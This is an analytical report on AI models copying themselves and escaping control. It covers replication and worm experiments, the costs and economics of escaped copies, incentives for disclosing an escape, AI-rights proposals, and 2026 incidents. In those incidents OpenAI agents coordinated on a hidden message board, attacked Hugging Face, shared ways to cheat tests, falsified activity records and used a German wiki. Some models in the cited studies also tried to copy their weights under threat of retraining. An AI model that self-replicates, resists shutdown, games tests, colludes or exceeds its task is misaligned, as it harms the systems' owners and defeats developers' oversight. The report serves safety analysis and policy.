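| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 |
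| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

The large increase from one generation to the next came mostly from improvement at ordinary system administration. Claude Opus 4.5 took over the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but got a copy working in only six. Its successor was much better at moving a large file and starting the software. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so these rates are probably too low for the best models of December 2026.

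Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to one in Finland, and the next spread to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped the last copy while it was still able to continue.

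This demonstration showed that a chain is possible, but it does not establish how often one would succeed. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, 19 percent of runs without a refusal succeeded at the first hop, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. At those rates, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three hops with one attempt at each, although a real copy could keep trying.

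The targets were also very easy. Each had one simple planted flaw, none of the defences a company would normally run, and hardware powerful enough for the model. The copies did not have to find their targets, because the researchers had put the next machine at a known address each time.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring growth. The Toronto researchers ran their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a contained network of 33 machines. Each run started from one agent and used an open-weight model small enough for a single processor. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started agents on 20.4, about 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Only 44 percent of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other agents tried again where one had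 failed.

Only five of the 33 machines represented computers that could run the model. Agents on the rest sent their requests elsewhere, so most of the 20 were harnesses without a copy of the weights. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors did all the inference because the researchers had too few chips to equip every network. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured processor in about 69 percent of 32 attempts. Purpose-built tools handled much of the copying.

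The growth was roughly linear at first, not exponential as the simple model would predict, and then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. It took about five days to reach half the network. Dividing the new agents by the number already running gives a rough acquisition rate of 2.5 per agent per week over those five days, and only about 0.7 over the last two.

Guan and colleagues had made the network deliberately vulnerable. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and was reachable from every other machine, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection. Nobody removed any agents. In the model's terms, the experiment measured *b* under ideal conditions with *d* set to zero.

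### From the laboratory to real networks

An escaped copy would multiply rapidly if the Palisade results carried over directly and it had a constant supply of targets. Each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, so a copy that tried once an hour and succeeded a third of the time would produce eight others in a day. Air and colleagues warn that this is faster than people can respond to incidents. They say the main obstacle in the real world is likely to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which they did not test.

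The acquisition rate is the number of suitable targets a copy finds per week, multiplied by its chance of success at each. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which allows a rough estimate of the removal rate, *d*. If detection always led to removal and the risk of detection stayed constant over time, *d* would be about 0.49 a week. For the population to grow, each copy of a model that succeeds at 33 percent of targets would then need to find about 1.5 suitable machines a week, while each copy of a model that succeeds at 81 percent would need to find about 0.6. If real defences cut the success rate to 5 percent, each copy would need to find almost 10.

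All of these inputs are uncertain. The ten-day figure covers intrusions in general. Many intruders try to stay hidden, but a language model keeps expensive processors busy, so defenders may notice it sooner. Guan and colleagues' late acquisition rate of 0.7 is only slightly above the removal rate implied by ten-day detection, even though their network had no defences. On this evidence, growth on company servers is plausible for a capable model but far from certain.

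Removal would be much quicker where one organisation owns the hardware and is looking for the copies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that the agents METR had examined inside AI companies could not have kept a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to stop it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The open internet has no single owner who could make such an effort, so a copy would be much harder to remove once it got out of the company's data centre.

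### The running cost of a copy

An escaped copy that doesn't break into other people's computers has to rent hardware. Air and colleagues put the rental price at $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, an older data-centre chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B, and $5 to $8 an hour for the two H100s that Qwen3.5-122B needs. A month has about 730 hours. The last two rows below use the same price per H100, $2.50 to $4 an hour, for a model with a trillion weights.

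| Model | Hardware | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $730–1,460 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $3,650–5,840 |
| One trillion weights, half a byte each | 7 H100s | $17.50–28 | $12,800–20,400 |
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 13 H100s | $32.50–52 | $23,700–38,000 |

The largest of these would have to earn $780 to $1,250 a day to cover its rent. Qu and colleagues' fuller condition is that expected income must at least cover inference, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. A copy that only breaks even cannot pay for another. If a copy starts a new one every two weeks and pays a week's rent for each before the new copy begins to earn, the first needs an income of one and a half times its own rent.

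Whether an AI agent could earn that much is unclear. Qu and colleagues mention one agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that pace it would make about $870 a month, enough for the cheapest A100 if it had no other costs. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, in which one leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have become much more capable since that 2025 result, so it is a poor guide to what they could earn now. One set of chips can serve many agents at once, so one copy could work on many jobs in parallel.

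A copy that sells its work honestly has to compete with every legal provider of AI, so greater capability does not guarantee that it can pay its rent. Customers can buy similar work from a developer who pays less for computing power and has no need to hide. As more capable models push down the price of such work, the copy's income falls, and its rent becomes harder to pay unless the rent falls as quickly. Fraud and extortion may pay better, but they draw attention and so raise *d*. The copy also needs a way to receive and spend money. Cryptocurrency wallets require no identity papers and some compute providers accept cryptocurrency, so the main barrier to renting is the providers' checks on customers. A human sponsor could pass those checks and pay the rent, and then the copy would not have to earn anything.

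A copy on stolen hardware pays no rent, so it has no break-even condition to meet. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm's attacker pays nothing for each additional infection, because the victims supply the processors and the electricity. But the owner of thirteen hijacked H100s loses the use of equipment worth $24,000 to $38,000 a month in rent, and a company whose cloud account pays for the copy will see the charge on its next bill. A copy on stolen hardware lasts only until the owner notices, while a rented one can stay as long as it pays and the provider asks no questions. Theft therefore raises *b*, since money no longer limits the number of copies, but it probably raises *d* as well.

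### Large files and scarce processors

Outside experts found the direction of the Palisade results alarming but thought the results had limited importance for now. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. He thinks a model as powerful as Claude Mythos can't feasibly replicate at present because it needs so much hardware. The experts also expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look very suspicious.

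Air and colleagues argue that the traffic would be hard to spot, because large downloads and newly started model servers are routine at organisations that work with AI. Their test runs moved about 119 gigabytes in several different ways, with no fixed pattern to watch for. The argument is strongest for the largest models. Few organisations other than AI companies and compute providers own thirteen H100s, and those that do routinely move terabytes. The transfer would stand out on the network of a hospital or a law firm, but a frontier model could not run there anyway.

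The shortage of hardware is harder to answer. Air and colleagues agree that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable processors. That lowers *K*, the number of machines copies could occupy, especially for frontier models. The Palisade experiments do not show a way around this, because Claude and GPT were installing a much smaller model. An escaped frontier model could also install small open-weight models as helpers. These would need little computing power and be easy to replace, but they would have the small model's abilities and training, so they would not be copies of the escaped model.

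For small models, the shortage may not last. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on cheap household electronics such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights ran a language model on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, could do the whole task, as could stronger models. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of 2026.

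A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests, so the same models might do worse on real devices. Even so, the work changes the balance of rates for weaker models. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, slow for a worm but much faster than in the invented example above. Doubling every three days means *b* exceeds *d* by about 1.6 a week, sixteen times the margin in that example. Removal would be slow because there is no central point to shut off and few people inspect their television box for unexpected software.

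The hardware objection therefore holds for the argument's original case, a copy of a secret frontier model, but is getting weaker for models that anyone can download. If a frontier model escaped in December 2026, it would be more likely to run as a few copies on rented or stolen data-centre chips than as a large population.

### Ability and inclination

The experiments by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues tested whether agents can replicate when they are told to or built to do so. Critics quoted by Live Science emphasized this point, and worry more about criminals using agents than about models spreading on their own. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously, even though their ability to replicate had risen twelvefold in two years.

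Some models try to replicate when under pressure. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents control of a group of servers and put them in difficult situations, such as being threatened with shutdown. Over half of the models attempted to replicate, according to a summary by Air and colleagues. In one run, an agent found that the number of running instances of its service was falling. It judged that adding instances to a doomed service was pointless, and started a separate service with the same software. This was far from an escape, because the new service ran on servers that the owner still controlled. An agent whose job is to keep a service running might also do this without any wish to survive.

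Training can greatly affect such behaviour. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after additional training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5 percent. Developers therefore cannot measure a model's inclination once and rely on the result.

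A person can also use a few sentences of instruction to give a model the goal of spreading. In the chain from Canada to India, each copy passed the original instruction to the next, so the goal travelled with the weights although nobody had trained it into the model. Refusals prevented replication only some of the time. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first hop and in none of 114 at the second. A reluctance to replicate makes a model less likely to start spreading by itself, but someone who wants it to spread can retrain it or keep rewording the instruction until it complies.

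## Who gains from running, hiding or reporting a copy

If a frontier model escaped, its survival would depend largely on people who had no part in training it, including the owners of the processors it ran on, anyone who rented them, and those who noticed the damage. Each would have to decide whether to run the copy, hide it, report it or ignore it.

The table lists what each of the main parties could gain or lose, and what each would probably do under the rules in force in December 2026. The last column is a forecast based on incentives, since nobody is known to have faced these choices over an escaped frontier model.

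| Party | Possible gains | Possible losses | Likely conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that lost the copy | Help with the search if it reports, undisturbed business if it does not | Customers, fines, lawsuits, its lead over rivals | Search privately, and report if exposure looks likely or the law clearly requires it |
| Rival developers | A finished model without the training bill | Prosecution, lawsuits, hidden faults in the model | Stay away if the same courts can reach them; otherwise perhaps study it in secret |
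| Criminals | A strong model with no provider reading their requests | Hardware bills, records, arrest | Run it quietly |
| States | Tools for spying and sabotage, insight into foreign technology | Retaliation, loss of control | Keep it secret |
| Compute providers | Rent | Unpaid bills, bad publicity | Check payments more than content, and act when told |
| Unwitting hosts | Almost nothing | Processor time, electricity, data | Wipe the machine and tell few people |
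| Victims | Help, possibly compensation | Their own customers' trust | Report large attacks, hide small ones |
| Insurers | Premiums | Many claims at once | Limit cover and demand records |

### The market value of a stolen model

Anyone who runs a stolen model saves the cost of training it. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) bases an argument on this saving, using an invented company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training a model called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. In a common story, the copy outgrows Alpha because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra cost of keeping a model safe and obedient.

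Xu and Shulman first raise the objection that Alpha starts with 100 to 1,000,000 times as many resources as the copy. They compare the copy to an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund. They estimate that even with much faster growth, the employee would need 13 years to catch up. This generously assumes that the employee's fortune doubles relative to the fund's every year. If the employee earned 10 percent a year and the fund earned 5 percent, catching up would take nearly 200 years.

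Xu and Shulman answer that the loss should be measured by the intellectual property taken, not the money. An employee who leaves with a fund's trading strategies takes perhaps 10 percent of the fund's value, not 0.01 percent. An escaped model likewise takes its developer's most valuable intellectual property, its own weights. A competitor, Beta, might pay a great deal for them. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta wins 10 to 50 percent of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth $50 billion to $1.5 trillion to Beta. Their assumptions give an upper figure of only $750 billion, but that is still a large share of the $1 trillion Alpha spent on training.

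In a comment on the essay, Ben Pace objects that competition between two sellers can cut profits by much more than half, because each can keep undercutting the other until the price falls to the cost of production. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer charges $10 for a batch of work, of which $4 pays for computing and $6 for training, staff and profit. Someone with stolen weights can charge $9 even if their computing costs $8. But the developer has already paid for training, so it can drop its price to $5 for a while, and its competitor would lose $3 on every batch sold at that price. The developer's greater resources protect it in a price war, though at $5 it would struggle to fund its next model.

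Those resources are less useful in markets where the developer cannot compete. Xu and Shulman mention buyers in countries that export controls had cut off from Alpha's technology, and another commenter points out that the copy could be sold illegally. Free open-weight models limit the price in every market, because Schneier estimates that the copy would put a buyer only a few months ahead of them.

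The argument also suggests that a thief who wants money would try to keep the weights scarce, since anyone else who has them could become a competitor. The people who passed LLaMA around were not selling anything and had no such reason to limit copying. A theft for profit might lead to fewer copies than a leak by enthusiasts, but those copies would be harder to find.

### Rivals, criminals and states

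A rival developer in the same country could hardly sell a stolen model openly, because courts could stop the sales and any employee who knew about the theft could reveal it. The rival could instead study the weights or use the model's output to train its own models, which outsiders would find much harder to prove. A company beyond the reach of the original developer's courts would have less to fear, but it would have to trust a model that might have been working against its previous owner.

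Criminals would want a stolen frontier model mainly for privacy, which open-weight models already offer for free. Paying for the hardware to run a stolen model makes sense only for work that open models cannot do, so the most likely users are gangs that already make a lot of money.

States can pay for the hardware to run a copy and can keep it secret. An intelligence agency that had stolen a model would keep quiet about it, and so might one that had discovered a foreign company's escaped copy, because reporting the discovery would reveal how the agency had found the copy and end its chance to study it. The developer's own government would have more reason to want the copy removed, but it might prefer to search without publicity.

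### Providers, hosts, victims and insurers

Compute providers have only a weak incentive to check whether a customer is an escaped copy. A copy of a model with a trillion weights might pay up to an estimated $38,000 a month, which would earn the provider $7,600 in profit at a margin of 20 percent, a figure chosen for illustration. That is too little to justify risking a scandal, but also too little to fund a thorough investigation of every similar customer. Providers already look for stolen payment cards because they lose money on them, so they would be more likely to catch a copy that pays by fraud than one with an honest income or a human sponsor.

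Companies in a similar position do act when someone reports a specific case. In July 2026 an agent that AISI was testing invented identities on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, and tried to persuade real people to run malicious code. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub suspended the account after AISI got in touch, and helped remove what the agent had left behind and warn affected users. If compute providers responded the same way, reports would raise the removal rate even if the providers never searched on their own.

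The owner of a hijacked machine wants the copy gone but has little reason to tell anyone. Wiping the disk ends the owner's problem, while a report might bring police, worried customers and a request to leave the machine untouched. But wiping the disk may also destroy the only clues to where other copies are. Many owners would not notice the copy. None of the three organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's misconfigured tests had detected the intrusion.

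Victims of an attack gain more from speaking up. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into, five days before OpenAI attributed the attack to its own models, and it also went to the police. A company that had quietly paid a ransom would have less to gain from publicity. Even a victim willing to speak up holds only some of the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler writes that the evidence in such cases lies with "parties with divergent interests in how it is interpreted".

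Insurers could push all of them towards openness by making cover depend on good records. Lowenstein Sandler expects insurers, like regulators and opposing lawyers, to ask what an agent's instructions were, which credentials it used and what it contacted. But copies of one model may exploit the same weakness everywhere at once. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If a single weakness exposes all the clients together, it still expects to pay $10 million a year on average, but about once a century it owes $1 billion. Many insurers would probably exclude or cap such losses, leaving victims to bear the rest.

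### A developer's choice between disclosure and silence

The developer usually has the best information about its own model, so its decision whether to disclose an escape matters most. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer learns that a copy of its model has probably escaped. Disclosure would cost it $200 million in lost business, legal work and delayed products. If it stays silent and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If the escape becomes known anyway, it pays the same $200 million plus a $300 million penalty for hiding it.

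Let *x* be the chance of exposure, *C* the cost of disclosure and *F* the penalty. Silence costs *x* × (*C* + *F*) on average, so disclosure is cheaper when *x* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *F*), which is 40 percent with these figures. Suppose outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering the escape. Ten employees also know, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it if the law does not protect them from dismissal, or 8 percent if it does.

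| Situation | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only outsiders could reveal it | 20% | $100m | $200m | Silence |
| Ten unprotected employees know | 34.6% | $173m | $200m | Silence |
| Ten protected employees know | 65.2% | $326m | $200m | Disclosure |
| Unprotected employees, penalty raised to $500m | 34.6% | $242m | $200m | Disclosure |
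| Unprotected employees, developer may report in confidence at half the cost | 34.6% | $173m | $100m | Disclosure |
| Unprotected employees, same $300m penalty even after disclosure | 34.6% | $173m | $500m | Silence |

Protecting employees who report a copy works well here because several people know about it and only one of them has to speak. An OpenAI employee who spoke outside the company would take a risk, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct.

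The last row resembles a real difficulty. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins (recounted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. Both companies had already disclosed the incidents. If a regulator punishes a disclosed incident as heavily as a concealed one, a company can expect to pay less by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 100 percent.

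If regulators left disclosed incidents alone, a developer could excuse careless testing by announcing what happened. Regulators could instead impose smaller fines for incidents that a developer reports promptly. The Commission has not fined either company and may yet take their openness into account, though it is unclear whether it can fine them, because the EU's AI Act exempts research. Companies may also volunteer incomplete information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the EU's AI Office demanded more information because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

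A developer's calculation about whether to report an escape leaves out the effects on everyone else. A search in the first weeks is the most likely to remove every copy, so silence harms the public most in that period, when the developer may still hope that nobody will find out. A penalty for hiding known escapes can also discourage a developer from looking for them. To counter that, the law would have to require companies to keep records, investigate, and report what they find.

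### The German wiki and other disclosures in 2026

OpenAI faced a similar choice in the summer of 2026, although no weights left the company, so this was not an escaped copy. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, AI agents began posting links on DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit, on 24 May. The site's moderator removed the links on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, using the site as a message board to share ways of cheating on the tasks OpenAI was testing them on. They saved backup copies when they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, though the tests may have ended.

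Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation.

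OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the company did not say when it had learned of the agents' activity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI's explanation was that the case was similar to ones it had already shared. The company also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. That argument has some merit, because EU rules set reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly.

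The wiki incident's similarity to the Hugging Face breach is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's silence. After the breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of other such cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by then, the resemblance was a reason to mention it. The timing fits the payoff example better, because a second admission soon after the first would have suggested a pattern and done more harm to OpenAI. OpenAI may also have thought exposure unlikely because the site was obscure, although the evidence was public and about half of the agents had signed with names that suggested a link to the company.

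Other disclosures that summer were faster. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs after OpenAI's announcement, told the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. None of them had noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Its admission may have done it less damage than usual, because a competitor had just admitted something worse. AISI stopped its agent within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July and published a report on 4 August. As a government body, it had no customers to lose. OpenAI published two reports in July, one of them about misbehaviour during internal use. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, by an engineer who spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars, calls them "unusually candid".

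These cases can't establish how often developers disclose incidents, because incidents that stay hidden can't be counted. They suggest that one disclosure can prompt others. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six more cases from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that in some of these cases agents made up data, hid mistakes or moved files onto the public internet without permission. Regular reports make each admission less newsworthy and therefore less damaging to the developer. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave out the cases that would hurt it most.

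Developers can also let outsiders investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the text notes.

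Wijk and colleagues add in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is useful because readers could not otherwise see this pressure. An investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle even if the developer never asks for gentle treatment. A legal right of access would weaken that reason.

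### Incentives for the copy itself

Like the people and organisations discussed so far, an AI system could respond to incentives if it pursues goals over time and takes other people's likely reactions into account. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should use these incentives by giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and does not depend on whether they are conscious.

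Salib and Goldstein start from a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A developer wants to switch off or retrain a system with the wrong goals. The system cannot achieve those goals once that happens, so it has reason to resist, which in turn gives people more reason to act first. These invented payoffs have the same structure, with the people's payoff first in each pair:

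| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Threats of punishment do little to deter the system, because it already expects people to switch it off. People could promise not to, but they might break that promise as AI becomes more capable, and in many cases the system would still gain more from attacking than from peace. The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

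Trade is supposed to change the payoffs. People might, for example, provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease. If repeated small deals add 4 to each side's payoff when both stay peaceful, each side gets 7 from peace and still only 5 from a surprise attack, so a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. But mutual attack also remains stable with these numbers, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by fighting and 0 by staying peaceful. Salib and Goldstein say the rights are not a complete solution.

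A similar offer might persuade an escaped copy to give itself up. In the earlier invented example, a single copy's line dies out with probability 0.8. If survival is worth 1 to the copy and extinction 0, hiding is worth 0.2. An offer to keep the model running under supervision would then have to be worth more than 0.2, or more than 0.4 if the copy thinks the promise has only a 50% chance of being kept.

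This only works if the copy compares outcomes in this way. It is doubtful that current models do, because instructions or further training can easily change what they pursue. An agent that replicates because its operator told it to may have no use for property. Salib and Goldstein write about future systems with more stable goals, so this weakness mainly limits what their proposal could do now.

Copying causes a deeper problem, because contracts require parties that courts can tell apart. If a system takes payment for a year's work and then makes ten copies of itself, it is unclear which of them owes the work and which owns the money. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) lists "Individuating 'AIs'" among its interview topics. The interview also covers reputation as an alternative to rights, but reputation depends on lasting identities, which may be hard to maintain. For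 example, the agent in AISI's test considered taking a new identity after a human reviewer challenged its contribution.

Rights could also help escaped copies last longer. A copy that could legally own money and rent servers would no longer need a human sponsor or stolen hardware, and its income could keep it running indefinitely. If escaped copies could expect a deal, escape would also become more attractive to models still under control. Developers could reduce that incentive by offering at least as much to models that stay, and by limiting any deal to copies that submit to supervision.

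## What groups of agents do that tests of one model miss

A safety test of one escaped copy, like a contract with one, covers a single agent. System-level dynamics can arise in at least three ways. Agents can coordinate, sharing discoveries and dividing work until the group achieves what no member could alone. Selection can change which agents are common, because variants that keep obtaining processors and money multiply, whatever their makers wanted. Agents and institutions can also change each other. After a wave of attacks, for example, companies may give their defensive agents wide powers, and later attackers can try to take over those agents.

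Identical copies can start coordinating within hours. Selection takes several generations and needs copies that differ, while feedback with institutions may take years. The evidence for coordination is therefore much better than for selection or feedback.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent in its own sandbox, but they all fetched software from one shared service.

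Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in the shared service and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

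The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would mark their answers. They had quickly found a shortcut to the flags, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym they concluded that an automated marker would check how they had obtained each flag and reject the shortcut. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the flags. Instead, the false belief spread on the message board as efficiently as useful discoveries did, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to deal with the supposed check.

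One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that started the board and became its main coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing risky steps. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. The rules often failed, as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan.

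Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin their runs. Many of these agents already expected to fail, so they often had little to lose. But one agent with a very large budget left also agreed after others urged it to. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment called off its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its task too high. Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity records.

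On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Another discovery the next morning drew in most of the others, raising participation in the attack from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to over 90 percent of the 533 then active. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack faded after about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs.

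### What the incident reveals about groups

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. One gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents also sometimes restrained each other. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But this was rare. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

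A test of one agent at a time could easily have missed this behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 10,000 starts a message board. A tester who examines 100 agents separately has a 1 percent chance of seeing this. If 30,000 agents run side by side, the chance that at least one starts a board is 95 percent (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰), and one is enough if the others can find the board.

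Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is plausible, because some experiments ended the run of the agent that tried them, so only other agents could use the results. But they did not base this judgement on a controlled comparison between agents with and without a message board. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated.

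The agents' habit of communicating came at least partly from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and its review found that some had learned to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable, which training then reinforced. Agents had left each other messages in May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared service, which erased a message board that agents had built. They built another within about two days, which suggests that closing one channel does little if the model has learned to look for a new one.

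The incident is only indirect evidence about escaped copies. Nobody has reported that the weights left OpenAI, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to spread or survive. OpenAI had started them together on related tasks, given them a shared service and paid for their processors. A few escaped copies on rented servers in different countries would first have to find one another, and might work for rival owners. But they would have the same habits, and the German wiki showed that agents can find places on the open internet to leave messages.

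The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes three problems: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate against other people's interests. The Hugging Face attack was collusion, with some miscoordination among the participants. The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Signed messages and clear rules would prevent accidents between agents doing legitimate work, but they also help agents working together against their developer.

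### Selection among copies

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet all three. He defines a system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and notes that harmful traits such as seeking power can raise fitness, just as useful traits can. He argues that competing companies and governments will adopt the most effective systems and hand over more decisions to them, even if those systems are deceptive or have weak moral constraints.

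In this argument, "selfish" is a technical term that does not imply intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the term to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors, because this reduces human control.

Unmodified copies of fixed weights don't meet Lewontin's condition of variation. Computers can copy a file exactly and check the result, so deleting 500 of 1,000 identical copies doesn't change the model that remains. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they multiply without varying. But the parts of an agent other than its weights can change.

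| Part of the agent | How it can come to vary | Whether a new copy inherits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Hardly at all, because copying is exact | There is no change to inherit |
| Instructions | The holder or the agent rewrites them | Yes, if the agent passes them on |
| Memory | Each copy has different experiences | Only if the memory travels with the copy |
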